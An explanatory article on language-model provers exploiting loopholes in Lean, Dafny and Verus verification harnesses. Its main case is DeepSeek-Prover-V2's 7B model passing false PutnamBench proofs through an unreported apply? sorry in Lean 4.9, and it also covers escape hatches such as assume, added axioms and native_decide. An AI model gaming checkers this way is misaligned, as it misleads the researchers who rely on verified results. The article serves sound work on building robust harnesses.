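# Language models exploiting loopholes in formal verification harnesses

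## What a proof checker certifies and what a harness adds

Formal verification means writing a claim in a precise logical language and having a computer program check the proof. The claim may be a mathematical theorem or a statement about software, such as that a function always returns a sorted list. For theorems, much current AI work uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people or language models write formal statements and proofs for the program to check. Similar tools for software include Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

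AI developers use these checkers to score models on benchmarks and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a proof that passes earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to produce similar output. Checkers are attractive largely because nobody has to read the proofs, which are often impossible for a person to read. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code.

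Some model output passes the checker without proving what the task asked for. It may contain a hidden gap, add an assumption, rely on unverified code, or prove a different or weaker statement. Most of these problems can occur even when the checker's logic is sound, because a proof checker certifies something quite narrow and other software has to check the rest.

### One theorem from source text to kernel

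Here is a small Lean theorem, adapted from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter of an introductory textbook:

```
theorem demo (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, assumes a proof of each (hp and hq), and concludes "p and q and p". The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that each try to construct part of the proof automatically. `apply And.intro` splits the goal p ∧ (q ∧ p) into two goals, p and q ∧ p. `exact hp` closes the goal p with the assumed proof hp. The remaining lines split q ∧ p and close the goals q and p in the same way.

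Lean's front end, the part around the kernel that reads source text, runs tactics and prints errors and warnings, handles all of this first. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* divides the work into stages. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macro expansion rewrites shorthand into more basic syntax. Elaboration then translates the result into Lean's much simpler core language, filling in whatever the author left implicit and running the tactics along the way. For the theorem above, the tactics leave behind this proof term:

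```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

The tactics themselves have disappeared, and a shorter script would have produced exactly the same term.

Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small part of the system that checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so checking a proof is type checking. Since hp has type p and hq has type q, the pair ⟨hq, hp⟩ has type q ∧ p, and putting hp in front gives a term of type p ∧ (q ∧ p). The `fun` at the start turns this into a function that takes any p and q, with a proof of each, and returns a proof of the conclusion. The function's type matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts it. If a buggy tactic had put hq in the last slot, the function would have returned a proof of p ∧ q ∧ q instead, and the kernel would have rejected it.

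Lean's kernel certifies that a proof term t has a formal statement T as its type, given an environment E. Logicians write this as E ⊢ t : T. The environment contains the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that Lean has accepted so far. The kernel does not use the English problem, the source file or the warnings on the screen to reach its verdict.

The kernel is deliberately small. The elaborator does the difficult searching, so a mistake in a tactic usually produces a term that the kernel rejects, and the user loses only some time. Because the proof term is explicit, other people have been able to write their own checkers for it, in Rust and in Lean itself (the official kernel is in C++). A separate tool, lean4checker, replays a build's stored results through the kernel, in case some code added a theorem to the environment without a check.

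The front end is much larger than the kernel, and users can extend it. Any command in a file can define new syntax for the commands after it, and elaboration can run arbitrary code, including code that reads and writes files. Lean users depend on both features every day. But because of them, the same text can produce a different T depending on the commands above it, and the machine that checks a submission also runs its code. The front end also produces the list of errors and warnings, so a program that uses this list to accept or reject proofs relies on the front end to report the kernel's result accurately.

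### Gaps, axioms and compiled code

A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof. People often use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, to sketch an argument before filling it in. The front end records it as the axiom `sorryAx`, which stands in for a proof of any statement, and prints a warning only for the declaration that contains the `sorry`. If a theorem cites an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`, the editor still puts blue double check marks next to the theorem, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference explains.

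An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, and any Lean user can declare one. If E contains an axiom h whose statement is T, then h is a term of type T, and the kernel has no grounds for complaint. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three: propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If sorryAx appears, there is a gap somewhere. A name outside the standard three that is neither sorryAx nor a marker of compiled code means that somebody declared an extra axiom, and the theorem is only as good as that axiom. (The theorem above depends on no axioms.)

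Computation alone can settle some statements, such as that a particular large number is prime. Lean's kernel can do the computation, but slowly. The tactic native_decide instead runs compiled code and admits the answer as an axiom, so the proof also depends on the Lean compiler and on every library annotation that swaps a function for a faster version. If a faster version disagrees with the original on even one input, a false statement may become provable. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that bugs of this kind have produced proofs of False, from which any statement can be proved.

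Up to Lean 4.28, the axiom list for a proof that used `native_decide` showed an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, each computation has had its own axiom with `_native` in the name, and 4.35 removed the old machinery. A program that searches for the old name will miss the new ones, but one that allows only the three standard axioms will catch both. Independent checkers cannot recheck these computations because they have no access to the Lean compiler.

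### How Dafny and Verus check programs

A Dafny programmer does not normally write out a proof term. The programmer annotates each method with a precondition (`requires`), which must hold before the method runs, and a postcondition (`ensures`), which must hold when it finishes. The tool then tries to prove that the code fits. A version of the first example in Dafny's getting-started guide computes an absolute value:

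```
method Abs(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if n < 0 { r := -n; } else { r := n; }
}
```

Dafny translates the program into verification conditions, logical formulas that must all hold if the code meets its specification. According to its user guide, Dafny checks them using Boogie, the verification system it builds on, and an SMT solver, typically Z3. An SMT solver automatically decides whether any values satisfy a formula about numbers, arrays and the like. Abs has two paths through its code, so there are two conditions to prove: if n < 0 then −n ≥ 0, and if n ≥ 0 then n ≥ 0. The solver looks for a value of n that breaks either condition. If it can establish that none exists, the method verifies. An error from Dafny may mean that the code is wrong, or only that the solver failed to find a proof.

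Loops need extra help, because the solver cannot follow a loop round an unknown number of times. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds on entering the loop and again after every pass. Suppose a counter i starts at 0 and goes up by one while i < n, where n is a natural number, and the programmer wants to conclude that i = n at the end. With the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, the solver has to prove three formulas:

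- on entry, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n;
- for each pass, if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n;
- after the loop, if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i is not less than n, then i = n.

All three hold. With the weaker invariant 0 ≤ i, the solver could prove only that i ≥ n, and the last step would fail. Much of the work in verified programming, for people and models, is finding invariants that are strong enough to be useful but still provable.

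The statements `assert` and `assume` look alike but have opposite effects. Let P be the facts established at some point in the program and Q a later goal. `assert A` requires the solver to prove that P implies A, after which A can be used. `assume A` requires no proof, and the later goal becomes "P and A together imply Q". If A contradicts P, this implication holds for every Q, including 2 + 2 = 5, because its left-hand side can never be true. Dafny's reference manual presents `assume` as a temporary aid, which the user should replace with `assert` once the missing part is ready. Dafny prints a warning for each use unless it is marked with the attribute `{:axiom}`. Similarly, the verifier accepts a lemma with no body, and only the compiler reports the missing proof, so a set-up that verifies programs without compiling them does not detect it.

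Verus applies the same method to Rust. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* explains that it checks each function separately, relying on the preconditions and postconditions of the other functions and ignoring their bodies. Verus also passes its formulas to the solver Z3. It has its own escape hatches, legitimate language features that make the verifier accept something unproved: `assume`, `admit`, the `external_body` tag, which skips checking a function's body, and tags that turn a lemma into an axiom.

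Dafny and Verus do not ordinarily produce a proof term that a small kernel can recheck, so their users have to rely on the translator that generates the formulas and on the solver, both of which are large programs.

### What the harness has to establish

A checker run on a file returns messages and an exit code. A harness is the software that runs the checker on a model's output and turns the result into a score or reward. A simple harness for Lean gives the model a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, saves the reply to a file, runs Lean on it, searches the output for errors and records a pass or fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues divide a benchmark into five steps (the informal problem, its translation into Lean, the model's attempt, the kernel's check and the reported metric) and point out that only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty.

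Five conditions must hold for a pass to mean that the model proved what someone wanted proved. The harness compares the submission against a reference statement, which is the trusted copy of the theorem or specification. Four of the conditions are easiest to see when the reference statement is false, because every pass is then a mistake, so the example here is 2 + 2 = 5.

1. The submitted theorem is the reference statement. If the harness looks only for a theorem with the right name, a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 under that name passes.
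2. The definitions behind the statement are unchanged. If the submission first redefines the notation so that "5" stands for 4, it can prove a line that still reads 2 + 2 = 5.
3. The kernel accepted the proof. If a fault in the front end lets the file finish without an error before any proof of 2 + 2 = 5 has reached the kernel, a harness that looks only for errors records a pass.
4. The proof uses only permitted axioms. If the submission declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom and cites it, the kernel accepts, and is right to by its own rules.
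5. The specification says what its author intended. If the postcondition of a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order and forgets to require a permutation of the input, a program that always returns an empty list verifies.

A missing kernel check is roughly what lay behind several accepted proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning.

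Lean users had described much of this by the spring of 2025. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) described a checker that would confirm a theorem against a trusted reference, allowing only a given set of axioms. He was willing to let it reject a few good proofs that it could not handle, as long as it never accepted a bad one. That priority seems right, particularly for training, because the model loses one reward when the harness rejects a good proof but gets an example to repeat when it accepts a bad one.

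Lean has its own tool, comparator, for checking untrusted proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference, a positive result means that the statement and every definition it uses match a trusted file, that the configured kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The manual also lists the assumptions that remain, including that the trusted file contains no human error.

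For Dafny and Verus, the harness has to compare the `requires` and `ensures` clauses, and usually the executable code, with the originals. A model allowed to edit the specification can strengthen the precondition until almost no input qualifies, or weaken the postcondition until almost any code satisfies it. The harness also has to look for escape hatches such as `assume` and `external_body`. Verus's guide to writing proofs with language models recommends a "cheat checker" for both checks. According to the guide, searching the added text for such words finds the escape hatches easily, but detecting changes to specifications or code precisely takes a parser.

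### False acceptance and weak specification

When any of the first four conditions fails, the harness can pass output that does not establish the reference statement, which is called a false acceptance. The sorting example failed differently. The harness worked and the proof validly showed that the program met the reference specification, but it was a weak specification, meaning one that requires less than its author intended. The Abs method above has the same defect. Its postcondition requires only r ≥ 0, so a body that always returns 0 also verifies. Adding the requirement that r equal either n or −n fixes this.

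False acceptances and weak specifications require different repairs. An engineer can fix a false acceptance by changing the harness or the checker. To fix a weak specification, someone who knows what the author intended has to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that more review of the dataset will not stop a proof from bypassing the kernel, and that restricting tactics will not supply a missing hypothesis.

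A mistaken statement can also be too hard. Xena gives a plausible formulation of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts the definition of a false statement and only a proof of it would fail. An error like this denies credit to a good prover. A prover gets unearned credit when the formal statement is easier than the original, because a requirement was dropped or the hypotheses contradict each other.

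*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) gives mathematicians the same warning that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a reader still has to find out what the statement means. That can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom used an AI system to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions on which the statement depends take up around 5,600 lines, by Xena's count. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Xena also found that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code do not state the paper's main theorem in Lean. OpenAI had never claimed that they did, so this is not a case of a harness being fooled. Still, the presence of Lean code is weak evidence for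 a paper's headline result until somebody has compared the two.

Even when the formal statement is correct and its Lean proof compiles, the English proof it was translated from may be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) considers an AI system that translates an English proof into Lean and produces a result that compiles with no `sorry` and no extra axioms. The theorem is then proved, but the system may have changed the argument to make it compile.

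### Exploits and intent

A model exploits a loophole when its output passes even though one of these conditions failed. The term describes the output and implies nothing about intent. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" however they were produced, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence about any model's aims. A prover trained by reinforcement learning may happen on a tactic that finishes without an error, receive the reward, and use the tactic more often afterwards. A prompted agent that writes `assume` after being told not to is better evidence of a disposition to take shortcuts, though it too may have lost track of the instruction. When a human researcher builds a false proof to test a tool, the result shows that the loophole exists, but not whether any model would find it.

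## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the unreported sorry in Lean 4.9

In April 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its Lean prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 671 billion (671B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested both on PutnamBench, which contained 658 formal statements of problems from the undergraduate Putnam mathematics competition. The 671B model solved 49 with 1,024 attempts per problem. The best earlier prover in their comparison had solved 8 of 644.

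Each model can either write out its reasoning before the proof or go straight to the proof. The PutnamBench scores at 1,024 attempts were:

| Model | Proof only | Reasoning, then proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23 | 11 |
| 671B | 16 | 49 |

The 7B model's result of 23 is odd. On the paper's other benchmarks, the 671B model beat the 7B model in the same mode, and written reasoning helped both. Here the 7B model did better without reasoning, and it solved 13 problems that the 671B model had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They had noticed that the 7B model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function from Lean's mathematics library that turns a cardinal number (the size of a set, possibly infinite) into a natural number, while the 671B model's proofs did not use it. The paper presented this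 as a technique for problems about finite sizes and printed two example proofs. Both were incomplete, and `Cardinal.toNat` helped such proofs get past the checker.

DeepSeek also used Lean's results to train the models. For the proof-only mode, it used expert iteration, in which the current best model attempted the remaining unsolved problems and every attempt that passed went into the data for fine-tuning the next model. For the reasoning mode, it used reinforcement learning, mainly with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. Each iteration used 256 problems with 32 candidate proofs each, so Lean checked 8,192 proofs per iteration. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the 7B model on proofs from both stages and trained it with the same reinforcement learning.

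### The proofs that used apply?

Jiang (2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*) opened a discussion of the result on the Lean community's chat forum on 30 April. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been running the 7B model locally, pointed out that both printed proofs used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance apart from it. Jason Rute added that one of the proofs ignored most of the problem's assumptions.

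`apply?` searches the library for lemmas that could apply to the current goal and prints suggestions for the user to paste in. If a suggestion finishes the goal, the proof is sound. If none does, `apply?` closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`, so that somebody halfway through a proof does not get an "unsolved goals" error for the goal they are working on. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search, treats `apply?` as equivalent to `sorry`. That is accurate only when the search fails, but it is a sensible rule for finished proofs.

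DeepSeek had also published its solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements drawn largely from school and olympiad competitions. A text search found `apply?` in one of them. The theorem says that if n non-negative real numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least n. The usual proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The model's proof stated that inequality as an intermediate step but had `apply?` where the inequality's own proof belonged, which left out almost all the mathematics in the problem.

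Lean 4.9, the version that DeepSeek used, printed no warning about the `sorry`. The 500-message display limit in the editor VS Code was not the cause, although the forum at first guessed that `apply?` had produced so many suggestions that the warning got lost among them. The REPL, a program that passes Lean code to the front end and returns its messages, has no such limit, and a reduced example with only 23 suggestions produced no warning either.

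### How a theorem vanished without an error

In *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, Zhu (2025) gave the reduced example, a two-line "proof" of False, and then traced it through Lean's source code. The explanation involves universe levels, the numbered levels into which Lean sorts types. The natural numbers are in Type 0, Type 0 is a member of Type 1, and so on. Cardinal numbers also have a level, and a proof that rewrites n as a cardinal usually leaves Lean to infer it. If nothing in the proof determines the level, Lean turns it into a parameter of the theorem, with a name such as `u_1`. But a theorem may only have level parameters that appear in its statement, and a statement about plain natural numbers has none, so Lean should report an error.

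In Lean 4.9, a theorem that combined such a level with a failed `apply?` went through these steps:

1. `apply?` finds nothing that closes the goal and fills it with a *synthetic* `sorry`. Lean uses this label for gaps that it creates itself after reporting an error. `apply?` had not reported one.
2. Once the tactics have run, Lean finds the stray level `u_1` and raises an error.
3. The error message includes an expression that contains the synthetic `sorry`. Lean hides messages of this kind, because normally they only repeat the consequences of an error that the user has already seen. Here there was no earlier error, so the user never sees one.
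4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem any further. The next step would have passed the proof to the kernel, added the theorem to the environment and printed the warning that the declaration uses `sorry`.

Lean then carries on to the end of the file. There is no error, no warning and no theorem.

The `sorry` goes unreported only when both ingredients are present. In Lean 4.9, a failed `apply?` in an otherwise ordinary proof gets the usual `sorry` warning, and an unsettled universe level next to an ordinary `sorry` gets the usual error. The proof detours through cardinals because the conversion supplies the unsettled level. In Jiang's thread, Rute sketched how this works with a "proof" that any two natural numbers n and m are equal. The first step says that n equals `Cardinal.toNat` of n, and the last says that `Cardinal.toNat` of m equals m, both of which are true.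 The middle step falsely claims that the two `Cardinal.toNat` values are equal, and gives `apply?` as the reason.

Zhu got one of the two printed proofs, for a 2005 Putnam problem, to pass in Lean 4.9 with no errors or warnings. The other, for a 2007 problem, has the same pattern but would not run as printed because its indentation was broken, perhaps when it was copied into the paper. In the miniF2F proof, a mention of a type at an unspecified universe level had the same effect as `Cardinal.toNat` in the Putnam proofs.

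### Which checks noticed

Huajian Xin, a co-author who had since left DeepSeek, explained in Jiang's thread that the checker for the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, relied on Lean's warning messages and that V2 should be using the same mechanism. Ren and colleagues also state that they kept the earlier testing environment. Such a checker passes a proof containing `sorry` if Lean gives no warning about it.

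Several more careful checks would have done no better:

| Check | Result for the missing theorem in Lean 4.9 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `lake build`, Lean's standard build command | Success, even when set to fail on warnings | The front end logged no error or warning |
| lean4checker | Pass | It rechecks the theorems that a build stored, and the build had not stored this one |
| `#print axioms` | Error: unknown constant | It looks the theorem up by name and cannot find it |

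Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, observed that `#print axioms` catches this proof for an unintended reason. The command is meant to reveal `sorryAx`, but here it prints no axiom list because there is no theorem to list axioms for. A harness that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would still have passed the proof. The harness has to check that a list appears and that it contains no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

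Rob Lewis's autograder, a program for marking students' Lean homework, also rejected the reduced example. For the same false theorem, it reported a missing declaration under Lean 4.9 and a proof containing `sorry` under Lean 4.15. It could do this because it checks the submission for each theorem required by a reference file.

### A different fault in Lean 4.19

The investigation also found a bug in `#print axioms`, which early discussion confused with the unreported `sorry`. When Zhu tested the miniF2F proof on Lean 4.19, then the newest version, `#print axioms` reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. Lean 4.18 had correctly listed `sorryAx`.

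In Lean 4.19, a stray universe level combined with any `sorry` did produce a visible error. But Lean then left the theorem in its general table of declarations without adding it to the kernel's table. `#print axioms` found the name in the general table, skipped it because the kernel had no record of it, and listed no axioms. Zhu traced this to the way newer versions process parts of a file in parallel. The kernel still rejected any later theorem that cited the faulty one.

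Rute at first thought the model had exploited this fault and announced that an AI agent had found a bug that even `#print axioms` would miss. Others objected that DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9, where `#print axioms` did not have this fault, and that as far as anyone knew, DeepSeek's harness never ran the command. Rute apologized for being too sensationalist. The two faults were easy to confuse because a leftover universe level triggers both, so the same DeepSeek proof could trigger either one depending on the Lean version.

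Neither the build nor `#print axioms` alone would have caught both faults. In Lean 4.9 the build succeeded and `#print axioms` failed, while in Lean 4.19 the build failed and `#print axioms` gave a clean result. Zhu advised running both checks for now, but cautioned that a future model might find a third front-end bug that gets past both.

### Affected versions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the `apply?` bug affects Lean versions before 4.20.0, but participants in the forum threads found it only in versions up to 4.12. Two changes to Lean explain the difference.

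The first, Lean's pull request 5402, moved the check for stray universe levels to a later stage and improved error recovery, so from version 4.13 on, the false theorem entered the environment and the `sorry` warning appeared. All three known DeepSeek proofs depend on the earlier behavior, which makes 4.12 the last version that accepts them without the warning. DeepSeek's Lean version was about ten months old at release, and a version from the previous winter would have exposed the gaps.

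But `apply?` could still leave an unreported gap elsewhere. Zhu found that Lean 4.19 gave no error or warning when a failed `apply?` was in the stated type of a certain kind of recursive definition, and filed a bug report. Two days later, Kim Morrison announced a fix (pull request 8231) for the third release candidate of Lean 4.20. The later cut-off is right for this broader bug. Nobody in either thread knew of any report of the bug's DeepSeek form before May 2025.

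### The rechecks and the revised paper

DeepSeek had released 439 miniF2F solutions, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half. Forum members ran `#print axioms` on all of them under Lean 4.9, and two failed. One of these passed when given more memory (about 18 gigabytes). The other was the `apply?` proof, which was in the validation half and was the only false proof of the 439. SafeVerify's developer, whose tool compares a compiled submission with a reference file, independently got the same result. The headline score of 88.9% on the test half did not change, and the validation score fell from 222 of 244 to 221.

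The PutnamBench proofs took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published them. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, who wrote that the forum discussion suggested these proofs were "nonsense" with an implicit `sorry`. That was a fair description of the two printed proofs, but on 3 June George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, reported in Jiang's thread that all 49 submitted proofs had passed SafeVerify. He also read them alongside the informal solutions and found that two of the formal statements had slight errors that made them much easier than the real problems. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the result was 47 of the 657 problems then in the benchmark. Tsoukalas still called the model a "step change". *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a later prover, compares its own result of 86 with the corrected 47.

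The drop from 49 to 47 therefore came from two valid proofs of weak specifications, not from `apply?`, and SafeVerify could not have caught them. The bug affected the 7B model's 13 additional problems, which took the total to 62 and which Tsoukalas's recheck did not cover. Without all 13, the 7B model would have 10 problems in proof-only mode, about the same as its 11 with reasoning. That fits with most of the 13 proofs being false but does not establish it, and some may have been sound.

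DeepSeek revised the paper in July 2025. According to posts in Jiang's thread that August, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and adds that the 671B model's outputs did not show the behavior. DeepSeek also removed the false proof from its published miniF2F solutions and lowered the corresponding entry in a results table from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18. (The revision describes an unrelated case too, in which a model proved a problem from the benchmark CombiBench by exploiting contradictory hypotheses.)

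Other developers changed their harnesses. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` unless the user turns it on. The system in *Prover Agent* (2025), which uses DeepSeek's 7B model among others, compiles each proof with `lake build` and checks that it contains no `apply?`. Under Lean 4.9, only the check for `apply?` would have stopped the false proofs.

### Lean's bug or DeepSeek's

The forum agreed fairly quickly on what had happened, but less on who was at fault. Morrison called it a bad user interface bug, because Lean had accepted text that appeared to prove False. He did not consider it a soundness bug, because nobody could use the "proof" to derive anything. On this view, an AI pipeline has to confirm for itself that the theorem it wants is in the environment. Morrison compared the case to a user redefining the word `theorem` so that it does nothing. Any file of theorems would then compile, and the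 kernel would not be at fault. Patrick Massot said more bluntly that the main bug was in a pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof.

Rute thought this placed too little blame on Lean. Very few Lean users check proofs with an outside program, and the usual one, lean4checker, would have passed these proofs anyway. Standard tactics could trigger the bug without any tampering with Lean or redefinitions. Rute argued that AI researchers would keep using whatever was easy unless Lean's developers supplied a robust and convenient grader.

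At first Zhu blamed the REPL, which would have confined the fault to the AI pipeline. But a fresh Lean 4.9 project without the REPL also failed to report the `sorry`, so the cause was in Lean's front end.

Lean had a bug, which its developers fixed. DeepSeek's harness had a more general weakness because it treated the absence of an error or warning as proof that the kernel had accepted the theorem. Any other front-end bug that suppressed a message could have had the same effect. Rute's objection shows that experienced Lean users were still working out in May 2025 which combination of checks was sufficient, so DeepSeek was not ignoring a settled standard.

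A smaller argument concerned whether `apply?` should close goals with `sorry` at all. Zhu wanted it to stop, for the benefit of people as well as models. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for humans to accommodate AI agents, and suggested an optional setting for agents.

### Whether the model learned the trick

The false proofs came from provers that DeepSeek had trained using Lean's verdicts as feedback, and nobody had asked them to look for loopholes. It is unclear whether training made the trick more common because Lean accepted it, or whether a few bad proofs passed by chance.

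A fair amount of circumstantial evidence suggests that the model learned to use this loophole. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by V1.5, which used the same testing environment. Ren and colleagues wrote that the 7B model used `Cardinal.toNat` "frequently" before anyone had told them what it did. The conversion serves no mathematical purpose in a step that `apply?` then fails to prove, but it hides the failure. Zhu first called the combination a coincidence, then withdrew this after reproducing the Putnam proof. The 7B model's advantage appeared on one benchmark, in one mode, where the paper had already singled out this pattern.

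Rute asked why, if `apply?` could prove anything, it appeared in only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions. This may partly be because `apply?` earned no reward in Lean 4.9 unless the proof also contained a stray universe level, so training would not have rewarded a model for finding only one of the two. Also, the pattern was common in samples from the released 7B model in proof-only mode, and the 439 solutions were not generated that way. Leni Aniva suggested that training might have stopped before the trick could become dominant.

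It is harder to say which stage of training was responsible. The paper credited reinforcement learning, but it describes that stage as improving the reasoning mode, and the pattern appeared in the proof-only mode, which DeepSeek had built up through expert iteration. It is therefore plausible that a false proof passed during expert iteration and the model learned to copy it through fine-tuning. However, the 671B model also learned from expert-iteration proofs and did not develop the pattern. *LeanTree* suggests that the 7B model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the larger one did not, but does not explain why. A count of such proofs over the course of training would settle much of this, but neither the April paper nor the forum discussion contains one.

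It is also uncertain which model wrote the false miniF2F proof. SafeVerify's author inferred that it was the 671B model, because the corrected entry was in a table of that model's results. But according to the table's caption, DeepSeek collected the validation solutions throughout the earlier training process and ran the 671B model only on the problems left over. The corrected entry had no problems left over. An earlier model may therefore have written the proof, in which case the proof probably went into the fine-tuning data along with the other accepted attempts.

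*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran the 7B model inside a search system and audited the proofs that passed. One proof, for a 1997 Putnam problem, tries two automatic tactics on a difficult step and falls back on `apply?` if they fail. Without the fallback, the proof does not compile. The source does not contain the word `sorry`, so the harness's text scan found nothing. The paper classes this as a potential exploit and attributes it to the Lean 4.9 bug. But `#print axioms` listed `sorryAx` for this theorem, so the theorem had entered the environment, whereas the theorems in DeepSeek's own false proofs never did. Scanning the source for `sorry` would miss a gap left by `apply?` in any version of Lean. The case is decent evidence that the 7B model still resorts to `apply?` when it is stuck, but it provides little evidence about whether the model learned to combine the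 tactic with a stray universe level.

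## Lean proofs that rest on native_decide or an added axiom

DeepSeek's false proofs passed because their theorems never reached the kernel. The kernel does receive and accept a theorem proved with `native_decide`, but that theorem depends on an extra axiom and is only as reliable as the compiled program behind that axiom.

### What the tactic adds to the trusted code

`native_decide` works on statements that a program can settle, such as "there are exactly 25 primes below 100". For such a statement P, Lean has a program c that returns true or false, and a proof that P holds if c = true. Lean must then establish that c = true. With the tactic `decide +kernel`, the kernel evaluates c itself by unfolding its definition step by step. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles c, runs it and, if the answer is true, adds "c = true" as an axiom.

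The compiled program could disagree with the definition if there is a bug in Lean's compiler, its runtime, or the precompiled library code that the runtime uses, for example for arithmetic on very large integers. A project that builds its checking programs into a library beforehand also relies on a C compiler, as *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that Lean finds the compiled checker by name and does not confirm that the library was built from the current definitions, so Lean can run an outdated checker. In a test with a toy checker and an outdated library, Lean accepted a proof of False.

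The faster versions that libraries substitute for some functions are harder to keep track of. Lean does not check that the two versions agree when the substitution is made with the `implemented_by` or `extern` tag. Rute asked for other known ways to reach a contradiction in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (2025), and forum members found one that needs no new tags or axioms. Lean's logic treated two readings of a running counter as equal, while the compiled program returned two different numbers. People built these examples to test Lean, so they do not show that a prover would find them. But in July 2025, Cameron Zwarich wrote in the same thread that he wanted to fix all the known faults, starting with those that reinforcement learning on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, was likely to hit.

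### Old and new names in the axiom list

Besides `Lean.trustCompiler`, older axiom lists showed one general entry, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, however many compiled computations a proof contained. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that this meant trusting an unlimited set of extensions to the compiler, so the entry was useful only for checking that it was absent. To illustrate, he built a false proof that appeared to come from `bv_decide`, a tactic for fixed-width binary numbers that also runs compiled code, but that relied on a hidden function replacement. The axiom list looked the same as for a genuine use of the tactic, and inspecting the definitions involved showed nothing unusual.

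In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced the change to one axiom per computation. Each axiom's name now includes the theorem's name, and a user can click on it to find the tactic call that added the axiom. Having one axiom per computation can produce a long list, as in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026), whose final theorem depends on the three standard axioms and 1,215 generated ones. A reader cannot tell from an axiom's name whether the computation behind it was faulty.

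The old names remained in use after the change. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (October 2026) lists both because the project calls the older mechanism directly to run 25 checking programs. The project does not use `native_decide`, so a harness that searched the source for that word could miss that the project relies on the compiler. For this reason, Rute had warned against banning tactics by text search.

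### The ProofGate audit

In May 2025 the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify ran the tool on published miniF2F solutions by Kimina-Prover, a Lean prover trained by reinforcement learning. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) reported that 11 of the solutions used `native_decide` and the rest passed.

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, later audited 635 published miniF2F proofs from two provers, running each proof with the library version that its prover used. They applied one rule that allowed the axioms for compiled code and a stricter one that did not:

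| Prover | Proofs audited | Pass if the compiler is trusted | Pass under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |

The 11 exceptions were exactly the proofs that used `native_decide`. The audit did not find that any of them was false. GasStationManager had looked at one with the help of OpenAI's model o3, and there the tactic only counted the elements of a small set. Still, the rule matters for the score. The Kimina proofs cover the test half of miniF2F, which has 244 problems, so the strict rule lowers the result from about 81% to 76%. (Kimina might have found other proofs for some of the 11 if the tactic had been unavailable.)

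DeepSeek had already removed the false `apply?` proof from its 439 solutions, which presumably explains why Yang and colleagues had 438. DeepSeek's perfect result in their audit therefore applies to the corrected release and is weak evidence of what the prover produced during training.

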